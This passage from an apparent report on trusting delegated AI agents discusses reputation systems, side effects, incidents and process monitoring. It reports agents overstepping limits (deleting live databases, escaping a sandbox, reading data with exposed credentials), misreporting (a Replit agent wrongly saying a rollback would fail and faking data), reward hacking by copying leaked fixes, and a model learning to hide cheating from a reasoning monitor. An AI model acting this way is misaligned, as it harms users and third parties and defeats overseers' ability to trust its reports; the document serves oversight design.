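These guarantees assume that the attacker controls none of the vendors the delegator already pays. A delegator that has never paid anyone sees no ratings, and a vendor with no customers in common receives none. The proof also assumes that honest customers have never paid the dishonest vendor, on the grounds that such payments would reflect real service. It therefore doesn't cover a vendor that has sold honest customers subtly wrong reports, and each payment from those customers can raise the vendor's score. The test would miss this problem too, because it measures whether Anduin predicts the next purchase, not whether the purchase turned out well.

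### Limits on how much a vendor can take

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) is designed to limit how much money honest buyers can have at risk with dishonest vendors at any one time, rather than to decide whether a vendor is good. It represents trust as a network of links, each with a dollar limit. A buyer can pay a vendor only if one or more chains of links between them have enough unused capacity for the payment.

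While a job is in progress, the payment uses up capacity along its path. If the delegator is satisfied, AgentValve restores that capacity and adds a direct link to the vendor, with capacity equal to the payment. If the delegator complains, the capacity is permanently lost. If the delegator gives a neutral response or doesn't respond before the deadline, AgentValve restores the capacity without adding a link.

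Suppose honest participants have links worth $20 in total to a group of fake vendors. The group can put at most $20 of their money at risk at once, even if it creates 10,000 identities that all vouch for one another. In tests with up to that many false identities, the amount at risk never exceeded the limit, but under two rules based on total ratings, it grew in proportion to the number of identities.

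AgentValve would also make it harder for a vendor to build trust through small jobs and then steal a large payment. The 50 jobs at $10 in the earlier example would add $500 of capacity, which is not enough for a $5,000 payment.

The system needs some honest participants to provide the first links. A new vendor can buy its first capacity from one of them for an equal, nonrefundable fee, so false identities can't get it for free. The network also has to be dense enough. AgentValve approved at most half of 100 sample payments on a sparse network built from Ethereum transactions, where 44 were too large for any path to carry. It approved nearly all of them on a larger simulated network. Approving a payment over a single direct link costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is reasonable for a market report but more than the one-cent median payment in Anduin's data.

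The limit applies to the amount at risk at any one time, not to total losses over time. It also covers only payments, so a vendor that leaks a customer list could cause damage far above the limit.

### When the record describes a different agent

A vendor can replace the model behind every one of its jobs overnight and keep the same name and ratings. Under ERC-8004, the owner can also change the file that describes an agent's services, or transfer the agent's identity to someone else. Someone who buys the identity could therefore acquire a good record without having done any of the work.

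Suppose a vendor has done 500 jobs, 98% of them good, and then switches to a cheaper model that is right only 80% of the time. After another 50 jobs, its lifetime average is still about 96%. The average over the last 50 jobs is 80%, but it is based on much less evidence.

A common compromise gives recent jobs more weight. The new score is (1 − *λ*) times the old score plus *λ* times the latest result. Gatta and colleagues also use this rule in their model. If *λ* is 0.05, the vendor's expected score falls to about 86% after 20 jobs with the new model and 81% after 50. A larger *λ* would reveal the change sooner, but one unlucky job would also lower an honest vendor's score more.

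Any such rule detects a change only after some customers have received worse work. A contract could require the vendor to announce model changes and start a separate record for each version. A dishonest vendor might not comply, and the model-substitution tests described above work poorly on remote agents. A new record for every update would also penalize vendors that improve their models often.

### Faults that never reach the score

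Customers can report only the faults they notice. The check used in earlier examples passes 95% of right artifacts and 30% of wrong ones. If customers relied on it, a vendor that is right 95% of the time would get good ratings on about 92% of its jobs, and a vendor that is right 60% of the time would get them on 69%. The ratings would still rank the two vendors correctly, but they would overstate the worse one's accuracy.

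Ratings can't rank vendors on a fault that customers can't detect. Suppose two vendors write otherwise equally good patches, but one hides a backdoor in every hundredth patch. Their scores will be the same, however many ratings they get. An agent that learns from its ratings may also neglect what customers don't notice, such as whether its sources support its claims.

Customers discover some faults months after rating the job. ERC-8004 lets them withdraw a rating, but they have little reason to do so. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that under AgentValve, a buyer who doesn't recognize a failure before the deadline may let the vendor recover its capacity and cause further losses. Positive feedback on faulty work even raises the vendor's limit. Ratings based on random audits, like the spot checks described earlier, would be better evidence than ordinary customers' ratings, but somebody would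 have to pay for the audits.

### Certification, insurance and bonds

In certification, an independent body tests the vendor before customers hire it. This helps an honest newcomer with no ratings, and a good examiner can look for faults that customers would miss. But the certificate describes the agent the examiner tested, so a model change can make it out of date too. Some credentials establish only who runs an agent, not how well it works. Ramji and colleagues add that reviewing every vendor by hand doesn't scale as the number of services grows and makes the market depend on one organization's judgment.

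Insurance pays the delegator after a loss, which a rating can't do. An insurer that covers many customers can also afford to inspect vendors and charge careless ones more. If a job has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, the insurance has to cost at least $100 on average, so the delegator can learn something about the risk from the price. But insurance can make a vendor less careful if someone else pays for its mistakes. The delegator also has to discover and prove a loss before making a claim, so an insurer that sets prices from past claims will underestimate the same hidden faults that ratings miss.

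A bond is a deposit that a vendor forfeits if it cheats, so it deters cheating even on a vendor's first job or under a new name. Friedman and Resnick note that, unlike an entry fee, a bond requires some authority to decide when a vendor has misbehaved. A biased or careless authority could take an honest vendor's money.

Bonds also tie up capital. In a simplified version of the model by Gatta and colleagues, a larger deposit never turns an honest vendor into a cheater as long as honest work remains profitable. This guarantee no longer holds if the deposit costs the vendor more than the fee. For example, a vendor that locks up $5,000 for a month when it could have earned 6% a year on the money loses $25, so a literature review that earns it $10 is no longer worth doing honestly.

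## Side effects that the artifact does not show

A vendor loses its deposit or its good rating only if somebody discovers what it did wrong. This is hardest with side effects, the changes and disclosures outside the artifact that the job didn't ask for. They fall into five broad kinds, though one action can belong to several:

| Kind of side effect | Example from the sales report job | Who might notice |
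|---|---|---|
| Changes to systems the agent can write to | It deletes last year's tables to make room | The delegator |
| Disclosure or retention of data | The vendor keeps the customer list afterwards | Often nobody |
| Money spent or commitments made | It promises a customer a discount | The delegator, when the customer asks for it |
| Access left open | It makes a private folder public to fetch a file, and leaves it that way | The delegator, or a stranger who finds the folder |
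| Harm to third parties | It uses a stray password to read a competitor's prices | The competitor, if it monitors its systems |

### Two runs that return the same file

Suppose two vendors receive the same customer list and sales records and return byte-for-byte identical reports. One vendor's agent did only the job, while the other's also uploaded the customer list to an outside server.

Any check that uses only the report cannot distinguish the two runs, so it is as likely to reject the honest run as the leaking one. No penalty based on such a check, however large, can deter the leak, because an honest vendor would be just as likely to be penalized.

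Better tests or a formal proof about the report wouldn't change this, and hiring more vendors would only put more copies of the list at risk.

### How people discovered the damage in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, during a freeze on all changes, he discovered that it had deleted a live database, according to Tom's Hardware. The database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission but told him that a rollback wouldn't restore the data. He recovered the data anyway. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback would also reverse database changes. The agent had also faked data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production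 database* (2025).

In April 2026, an agent working on a test version of PocketOS, a system for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. The disruption to rental businesses would have made the loss easy to notice. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the hosting company, Railway, first indicated that it couldn't recover the data but later restored it.

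Sometimes the agent itself reports the damage. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the agent told the developer that the database was gone and took the blame. Backups restored only part of the data.

Disclosures are harder to notice because nothing goes missing. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that an outsider, Glow, found more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 technology firms that coding agents had put in public code repositories. Some showed customer records or unreleased features.

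An agent's side effects can harm people and companies that had no part in hiring it. In October 2026, an agent in a security researcher's test escaped its isolated environment and got into an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that makes software for developers. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) dates the first access to October 25. WorkOS noticed the intrusion on October 30, when the agent retrieved customer records in bulk and the number of queries jumped. It learned that an AI agent was responsible only after the researcher came forward.

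Some organizations affected by an agent's side effects do not notice them. The same month, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that agents from several AI developers had read personal data and business records in Indian organizations' live systems during testing. The agents had used login details exposed in places such as public code. According to Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In* (2026), the organizations "could not detect the unauthorised access on their own". The access became known because the developers reported it and CERT-In searched for it.

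Known incidents probably overrepresent deletions, since people notice when something they need is gone. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells data security software, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but a list of known cases can't show how often such damage occurs. Lemkin could at least question the agent, whereas a delegator using A2A might receive only a file and the status "completed".

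### How often agents cause harm while completing a task

Benchmarks can measure side effects because researchers control the whole environment. One task in *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires a script that adds the contents of one file to another and doesn't add them again if someone runs it twice. An agent met the second requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. The merged file was correct, so the run passed the task's test.

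Chen and colleagues ran four models on 150 tasks of this kind:

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it and caused the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

About 61% of the completed runs caused the harm. This is not the rate to expect on ordinary jobs, because the researchers had an AI model reword harmless requests until a weaker agent completed the task and also did damage, then kept the best examples for the benchmark. People reviewed 25 of the tasks and judged 84% of them valid. However, each task tests for only one harm, so the figures leave out any others.

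Rates are lower for office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change the user hadn't authorized. Many of these were on ambiguous tasks, where the agent should have asked a question first. On clear tasks, the figure was 4.1%. In a typical violation, the agent answered a customer's email about an outage, as requested, but also posted a comment on the company's internal ticket. About half of the runs with violations had effects outside the workspace, such as a stray email to a customer.

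A vendor's success rate is a poor guide to how often its agent causes side effects. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, so customers who rated them only on results would have seen almost no difference. But GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

How often an agent oversteps also depends on the software around the model. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports out-of-scope actions in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, the share ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. The lowest rates came from a product that stops to ask before continuing. A delegator that knows only which model a vendor uses therefore doesn't know how likely the agent is to overstep.

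The wording of the request can make a large difference. When Qu and colleagues removed a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do, the rate for Claude Code rose from zero to 17.1% on otherwise identical tasks. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), many of the instructions were deliberately vague about what to change or how far to go. In 56% to 68% of the runs where an agent acted, it affected the wrong object or went too far. A delegator should therefore spell out the limits of the job, although a hostile agent would ignore them.

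Two other tests looked at confidential information. *SNARE* (2026), which searched for harmless tasks that provoke this behavior, describes a database migration in which all four agents tested exposed the live system's login details. The security company Cyberhaven found that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated publishing tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks. Its agents also had permission to publish externally, so the figure shouldn't be applied to agents without it.

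### Comparing systems before and after the job

A delegator can find many changes to its own systems without knowing what the agent did:

1. Before the job, it records the state of everything the agent could change. This includes user accounts, passwords and keys, sharing settings and scheduled programs as well as files.
2. It lists the changes that the job allows.
3. After the job, it ends the agent's access and records the state again.
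4. It removes the allowed changes from the list of differences and investigates the rest.

In the file-merging example, the comparison would show changes to both the merged file and the source file. The job allows the change to the merged file, but the emptied source file would still need an explanation. Ji and colleagues scored their benchmark in much the same way, using one list of objects the agent should change and another of objects it must leave alone. A hash of each file is enough to show that it changed, but the delegator needs a backup to restore it.

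The comparison works best on a system that nobody else is using, because other people's changes would otherwise get mixed in. It also misses anything the agent reverses before the end. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that widens a file's permissions and later restores them. A stranger could have read the file in between. Reading and copying usually leave the data unchanged, so the comparison can miss them too. The delegator's own access logs may show which records the agent read, but not what happened to them afterwards.

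The delegator normally has no earlier state of the vendor's or a third party's servers to compare with. In the pair of runs above, both agents had received the customer list and the upload took place entirely on the vendor's side, so the delegator's records could be identical for both runs.

Third parties may detect harm themselves, as WorkOS did, but may not know which agent caused it or whose job it was doing. Zhu and Cai argue that people affected by an agent need their own ways to be notified, object and get a remedy, because they may have had no part in hiring or running it.

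### Why an output can't show that the vendor deleted the data

A vendor normally delivers the artifact before it deletes the delegator's data, so the delegator can't tell from the artifact whether the vendor later deleted the data or stored it permanently. Asking the agent later whether it remembers the data doesn't help either, because the vendor can keep a copy that the agent never uses.

A signed deletion notice shows who promised to delete the data, but it doesn't rule out copies in backups, error logs or a subcontractor's files. Trusted hardware could reduce the risk if the delegator encrypted its data so that only a known program in an enclave could read it, and that program had no way to save or send the data. Many agents couldn't meet the last condition because they need to call outside models and tools. Where it could be met, the assurance would come from evidence about the program,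 not from the artifact.

Many AI services offer "zero data retention", a setting that is supposed to stop them from keeping a customer's requests. Between July and November 2026, a security team led by HD Moore at Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing unique fake secrets such as passwords and web addresses, and watched for anyone using them. Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) reports that the test revealed break-ins at three providers, stolen prompts and ignored retention settings. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), attackers used some fake secrets from prompts sent with the zero-retention setting on.

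Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that none of the three providers knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them, although the earliest dated from mid-July. Even an honest vendor can therefore be wrong when it says that nobody else has the data. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, removed three of them and stopped listing 125 endpoints as eligible for zero retention.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

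The surest way to prevent a leak is not to send the data. For a sales report by region, the delegator could replace customers' names with numbers or remove them. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks expose more private information when they need a lot of sensitive background, and that tasks needing little can go to less trusted agents. But removing details can make the artifact worse, and some jobs, such as writing to individual customers, require them.

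Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting or altering records, but not from copying them. The permission also has to be narrow. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the PocketOS agent could reach the live system from a test job because its access token had broad permissions.

Access that expires when the job is due keeps an agent, or anyone who steals its password, from coming back later, but it does little against fast damage. A one-hour limit would not have saved the PocketOS database, or the 48,000 files that Claude Code allegedly deleted in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. An agent that can create accounts or keys could make one that outlasts its own access, so the delegator should look for new ones in the comparison.

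A spending limit caps direct losses. If the agent has a prepaid card with $200 on it, it can waste at most $200. The limit doesn't cover promises, such as an email accepting a supplier's terms. It also has to apply to every account the agent can spend from, including cloud computing accounts.

Working on a copy protects the original from changes. The delegator gives the agent a copy of the database, compares it with the original afterwards, and makes the approved changes itself. After Lemkin's experience, Replit introduced automatic separation between development and live databases. An agent with access to a TV production's server reportedly erased a finished season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). A separate working copy would have limited such a loss. But a copy contains the same confidential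 information as the original, and if it also contains working passwords for the live system, the agent can still reach that system.

### Planted records that reveal a leak

The fake secrets in the Dragos test are called canary tokens. A delegator can plant similar markers in the data it sends, such as a fictional customer with a unique email address, or a cloud password that triggers an alert when someone tries it. If the delegator gives each vendor different markers, it can tell whose copy leaked.

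An alert can come quickly. The blogger hrbrmstr left fake Amazon cloud credentials on decoy servers (*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, 2026). Thieves took 53 of them over six days and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. If the credentials had been real, their owner could have had to pay for that use.

Markers in a customer list work only if somebody uses the marked records. Suppose a list of 10,000 customers includes 20 fictional ones, and whoever obtains it emails 500 people at random. Each fictional customer has a 5% chance of receiving an email, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. With 100 fictional customers, the chance rises to over 99%. The delegator would then have to remove the fictional customers' effects from the artifact, and an agent might notice and avoid records that look false.

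An alert shows that the data got out, but not whether the vendor, a subcontractor or an intruder was responsible. The absence of an alert is much weaker evidence that the data did not get out, because a vendor could store the list for years, or train a model on it, without ever contacting a fictional customer.

### Delaying steps that can't be undone

The delegator can also set its systems to delay deletions, payments and outgoing emails for a fixed period. At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours, but a single command could erase a live database and its backups without confirmation. Railway has since extended the delay to more cases.

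A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If each wrong deletion has a 50% chance of being noticed each day, a 48-hour delay will still let a quarter of them through. Requiring a person to approve each step would catch more in principle, but people may approve requests without much thought. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests.

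The delegator can instead tell the agent to ask before making changes. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, such a rule reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but the share of tasks that met their goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. The rule also works only if the agent follows it, unlike a delay built into the delegator's own systems. Neither measure can stop an agent from uploading the customer list from the vendor's server, because the upload doesn't pass through a system the delegator controls.

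## What sight of the process would add

A complete record of the agent's searches, commands and tool calls would have exposed the upload of the customer list. For ordinary jobs, though, a delegator might reasonably think it can do without one. The argument has three premises:

1. The delegator cares only about the result.
2. The delegator can assess the result.
3. A vendor's past results predict its future ones.

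If all three premises hold, the delegator can accept good artifacts, reject bad ones and hire the vendors with the best results. A record of the process would change none of these decisions. A machine-checked proof of a statement the delegator chose comes close to this ideal, and the third premise is unnecessary there because the delegator can check every delivery.

### Where the premises fail

The first premise fails whenever side effects matter. It can also fail when a job involves other people. For example, a customer service agent can tell a customer something false about the refund rules and still leave the right booking in the database.

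Checking results fails when tests are weak or when the evidence arrives too late. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote tests for bugs that nobody had fixed yet. Of the 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty code, only 208 (28.8%) were useful, meaning they passed after the real fix and kept failing after an unrelated change. A delegator that received the tests before the fix existed could not have identified the useful ones by running them.

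The third premise holds only if whatever produced the good results will also be present next time. Peralta and colleagues read the discussions around 353 rejected patches from coding agents and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplicate work or inactivity, and the rest had no visible explanation. Of 364 accepted patches, 28 included changes made by a reviewer. A delegator that counted only acceptances and rejections would blame agents for some rejections that had little to do with them and credit them with some of the reviewers' work.

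Agents with similar success rates can also have different weaknesses. The small web-browsing agents in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) all succeeded on 34% to 37% of tasks. Their records showed that one was good at finding the right item but poor at completing the final step, while another looked at too little information. A delegator could discover this by testing searching and completion separately, but only if it already suspected that they differed.

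### Fixes copied from a project's later history

On SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, the agent is supposed to get each project as it stood before the fix, but some copies also contained the project's later history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that this leak appeared first in SWE-bench and later in SWE-Bench Pro.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one agent that used such a leak. Before editing any code, the agent searched the history for the issue number and opened the original fix. It reproduced the fix almost line for line, and its patch passed the tests. An agent that had worked out the cause of the bug could have produced the same patch.

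An audit by the coding company Cursor suggests that copying can be very common. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without telling it which had passed. The auditor judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs, usually from the public web and less often from the project's history.

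When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. These figures also suggest that a model may copy a fix it could have written itself. Opus 4.8 had solved about 55% of all the tasks by copying fixes, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer look them up, so it could probably have fixed about three-quarters of those bugs by itself.

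Other measurements found smaller effects. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that leaked history raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9%. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing the later history. No model's score improved, and the losses included 8.0 points for Opus 4.7 and 2.0 for Qwen 3.6-flash.

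If the delegator only wants this bug fixed, a copied fix may be as good as an original one. But if the delegator uses the result to choose a vendor for a new bug, it should expect something closer to 73% than to 87%, because there will be no fix to copy.

One remedy is to read the record of the agent's run. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation that fails an otherwise successful run if its record contains either of two commands for viewing a project's history. The rule can also fail legitimate runs, since developers use these commands for ordinary reasons. A delegator who can't see the record can instead test vendors on private problems that have no published solution.

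Similarly, training data can pass a safety screen and still harm the model trained on it.

### When another signal is worth having

Economists have a precise account of when information about conduct is useful. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) considers a case where one party pays another whose effort it can't see, and the result depends on both effort and luck. The paper gives the condition, now known as the informativeness principle, under which a further signal allows a better contract than one based on the result alone.

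Let *x* be the result, *y* the further signal and *a* the vendor's conduct. The signal is useless if the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together can be written as

*f*(*x*, *y* | *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x* | *a*).

Conduct then affects only the second factor, which doesn't contain *y*, so once the delegator knows the result, it learns nothing more about conduct from the signal. If the probability can't be split this way, the signal has some value, even if it is noisy.

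Suppose a careful agent gets a sales report right 90% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time. A trustworthy record shows whether the agent opened every regional table. Careful agents do so on 95% of jobs and careless ones on 20%, whether or not the report turns out right. If the delegator starts out thinking that both kinds of agent are equally likely, it should conclude:

| Report | Chance the agent was careful, from the report alone | If the record shows every table opened | If it shows a table skipped |
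|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 88% | 9% |
| Wrong | 20% | 54% | 2% |

A wrong report with a good record of how it was produced is better evidence of care than a correct report with a poor record. But a "completed" status adds no information if the vendor's server assigns it to every delivered file.

The principle has limits. Holmstrom assumes that the party doing the work dislikes risk. Paying it by results exposes it to bad luck, so it wants extra pay, and a better signal of effort reduces that extra pay. Harris and Raviv (1979) show that monitoring brings no gain if the party is indifferent to risk, or if its actions can be worked out exactly from the payoff.

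A vendor with thousands of customers may care little about luck on any one job, which makes payment by results more attractive. But the vendor must be able to pay for the losses it causes, and those losses must be discovered. The principle also leaves out the cost of obtaining a record, so even a useful one may not be worth buying.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers work with several parts, only some of which the payer can measure. Rewarding the measurable parts can draw effort away from the rest. The blog Healthcare Economist applies this to doctors, whom insurers can pay for the quality they observe but not for bedside manner.

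Suppose a vendor has ten hours of computing time for a market report. It can spend them checking figures or searching for important facts the report would otherwise omit, but the delegator can verify only the checking. Each activity is worth $100 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so each additional hour adds less value than the one before.

With a flat fee, the vendor gains nothing by favoring either activity and may as well split the time equally, as the delegator asked. The report is then worth about $447, with each activity contributing about $224. If the delegator adds a bonus for accurate figures, the vendor spends all ten hours on them, which improves the figures but reduces the report's value to $316.

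With a flat fee, the vendor may do less work. If it spent only five hours on the report, split equally, the value would again be $316. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the delegator should therefore offer a bonus only if the vendor would work less than five hours for a flat fee.

A reliable record of the searches would let the delegator reward both activities. Without one, it could use another idea from the paper and split the jobs between two vendors, paying one a bonus for checking figures and the other a flat fee for looking for omissions.

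### From checking reasoning to checking actions

AI researchers first compared feedback on process and feedback on outcomes as ways of training models. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* that rewarding only final answers produced about as many right answers as rewarding each step, with less labeling. But to get the steps right, models needed feedback on the steps, or feedback from a trained model that imitated it. Among the right answers from their best system, 3.4% had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

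In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained graders to choose among many solutions to harder problems. A grader trained on individual steps chose a right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), however, reported training mainly with rewards for correct final answers and listed rewards for individual steps among its unsuccessful attempts. Interest in the process has since grown in evaluating agents, whose records contain actions as well as reasoning. *GroundEval* (2026), for example, scores only actions that an outsider can observe, so its scores don't depend on whether the agent describes its reasoning honestly.

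### The same runs scored twice

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, scored the same agent runs twice, once by final state and once by the full record. The agents helped simulated customers with shop orders and flights on a benchmark called τ-bench. To pass the stricter full-record test, an agent also had to follow the company's rules, describe them correctly, report data accurately, have done what it said it had done, respect the customer's wishes and answer every question.

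| Model | Shop: final state | Shop: full record | Airline: final state | Airline: full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes contained a violation, depending on the model and the type of task. On shop tasks, Mistral did better than Kimi when judged by final state but worse when judged by the full record, so a delegator would choose a different vendor depending on the method. An AI judge scored the records, and the researchers confirmed about 94% to 95% of the 131 airline cases it flagged.

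Many of these violations were false statements to the customer. A delegator that kept the conversation could check those statements against its own rules and data, without access to the agent's private work.

The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a violation. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores broke some procedural rule. But the runs used an old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one common violation was sending text and a tool call in the same message, which need not affect the result.

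*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) reports a smaller gap with newer models on 555 business tasks. Judging four systems only by the agent's reply overstated their success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points compared with using all the checks. Checking whether the agent had taken the required actions removed 45 to 50 apparent successes per system. The rest of the gap came from other checks, including some on the final state.

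One example shows why a record of actions can't replace a check of the result. An agent charged a customer's $15.50 order twice. Its reply was acceptable, and it had taken the required actions in the required order. The mistake was visible only in the final state, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

An agent can reach correct results in different ways. *DetourBench* (2026) gave agents the same problems with and without a sentence pointing to a useful view of the data. Across 176 pairs of runs in which the agent succeeded both times, it read an average of 2.72 items outside the task's scope without the sentence and 0.91 with it. The delegator would want to know about that reading if the items were confidential.

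None of these comparisons shows how much a record helps a delegator that already has the result. Yan and colleagues tested this in what is effectively an experiment on the informativeness principle. They first predicted which of 1,255 runs had produced a useful test, using only the visible result and the cost of the run. They then added a score from an AI judge that had read the record.

The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen good run gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing scores 50%. Predictions based on the result and cost alone scored about 83%. Adding a judge with 32 billion parameters raised this to about 88%, while four smaller judges gave no clear improvement. The judge helped most when the visible result was least informative. Of the 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty code, 42% of those with above-average process scores were useful,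 compared with 17% of the others.

The benefit may not carry over to other jobs, because two software projects supplied 91% of the useful tests and the agents were small open models. For the strongest of the three agents, the judge added only about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance.

### The case against relying on records

A log supplied by the vendor is another artifact, so the delegator has to ask whether it is accurate, just as it had to ask about the report. The vendor can delete the line that shows the upload, or upload with a second program that the log doesn't cover. A signature would show only that the vendor released the log.

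Such logs are still useful, because a false entry may contradict the delegator's own database records, and a contract can make falsifying a log a separate offense. Evidence from systems the vendor doesn't control is stronger. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined the agent's record with logs from the services the agent used and a snapshot of its environment after the job.

The agent's stated reasoning is weaker evidence than its actions. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), researchers penalized a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat, so a delegator that read only the reasoning would have thought the cheating had stopped.

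Reading a full record can also take longer than checking the result. If the agent behind the sales report took one action every ten seconds for seven and a half hours, its record would contain 2,700 actions. A person who spent 15 seconds on each would need more than 11 hours. An AI reader would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless action in 100, someone would have to investigate 27 false alarms.

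An AI reader can miss violations too. Ye and colleagues gave a model the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the grading program's code. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their complete grading system found, and 15 of the 118 failures to handle errors properly. When the model was also given the services' logs, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. Simple programs caught those 12 violations by comparing the agent's actions with a list of forbidden ones.

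Finally, observation can make the work worse. Andrea Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between observing the consequences of an expert's decision and observing the decision itself. If others can see the decision, an expert who wants to look competent may ignore their own evidence and do what people usually expect of a competent expert.

Suppose 70% of a company's outages start in the database and 30% in the network. An able agent always reads the clues correctly and starts in the right place, while a weak one starts in each place half the time. If both kinds are equally common, an observer should put the chance that an agent is able at 58% if it starts with the database and 37.5% if it starts with the network. An agent judged by its first step therefore looks better if it starts with the database, even when the clues point to the network.

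If every agent does this, repairs take longer and the delegator can no longer tell able agents from weak ones. An agent judged only by whether it ended the outage would do best by following the clues. Prat's model is about people with careers to protect, but vendors also have reputations, and they could train their agents to produce records that look good.

### Showing part of the record

A delegator and a vendor can agree to share less than the full record of an agent's work. The simplest option is a set of counts. Yan and colleagues added eight simple measures to their predictions, including how many files the agent had read, how many searches it had made and whether it had ever run its own test. This reduced the large judge's contribution from 5.0 to 2.0 percentage points, so the counts captured most of what the judge had added. They also reveal much less about how a vendor's agent works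 than a full record would.

Counts are also easy to inflate. If the delegator pays more for reports with many searches, an agent can run searches and ignore the results, as the multitask model would predict. It is safer to use counts to decide which reports to examine more closely than to base payment on them.

The vendor could instead provide the record with confidential material removed. When Yan and colleagues hid everything the agent's tools had returned, the large judge did about as well as before, but one of the smaller judges did worse. Most of what remained was the agent's own account of its work, which a dishonest agent could make up, so the large judge's result is less reassuring than it sounds.

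A delegator with a specific concern may need only a yes or no. A program could search the full record for forbidden actions, such as opening the payroll folder, and report whether it found any. If the program ran in a protected environment, the vendor wouldn't have to reveal anything else in the record, although the program would still miss any actions that weren't recorded. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on which actions are forbidden, so this works better for known risks than for unexpected ones.

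The vendor could also commit to a record of the agent's actions when it delivers the artifact. The delegator would then select parts at random, and the vendor would reveal only those. This keeps most of the record private and leaves the delegator less to read. But a random sample is likely to miss a single bad action among thousands, just as a spot check is likely to miss one fatal dose in a long table.

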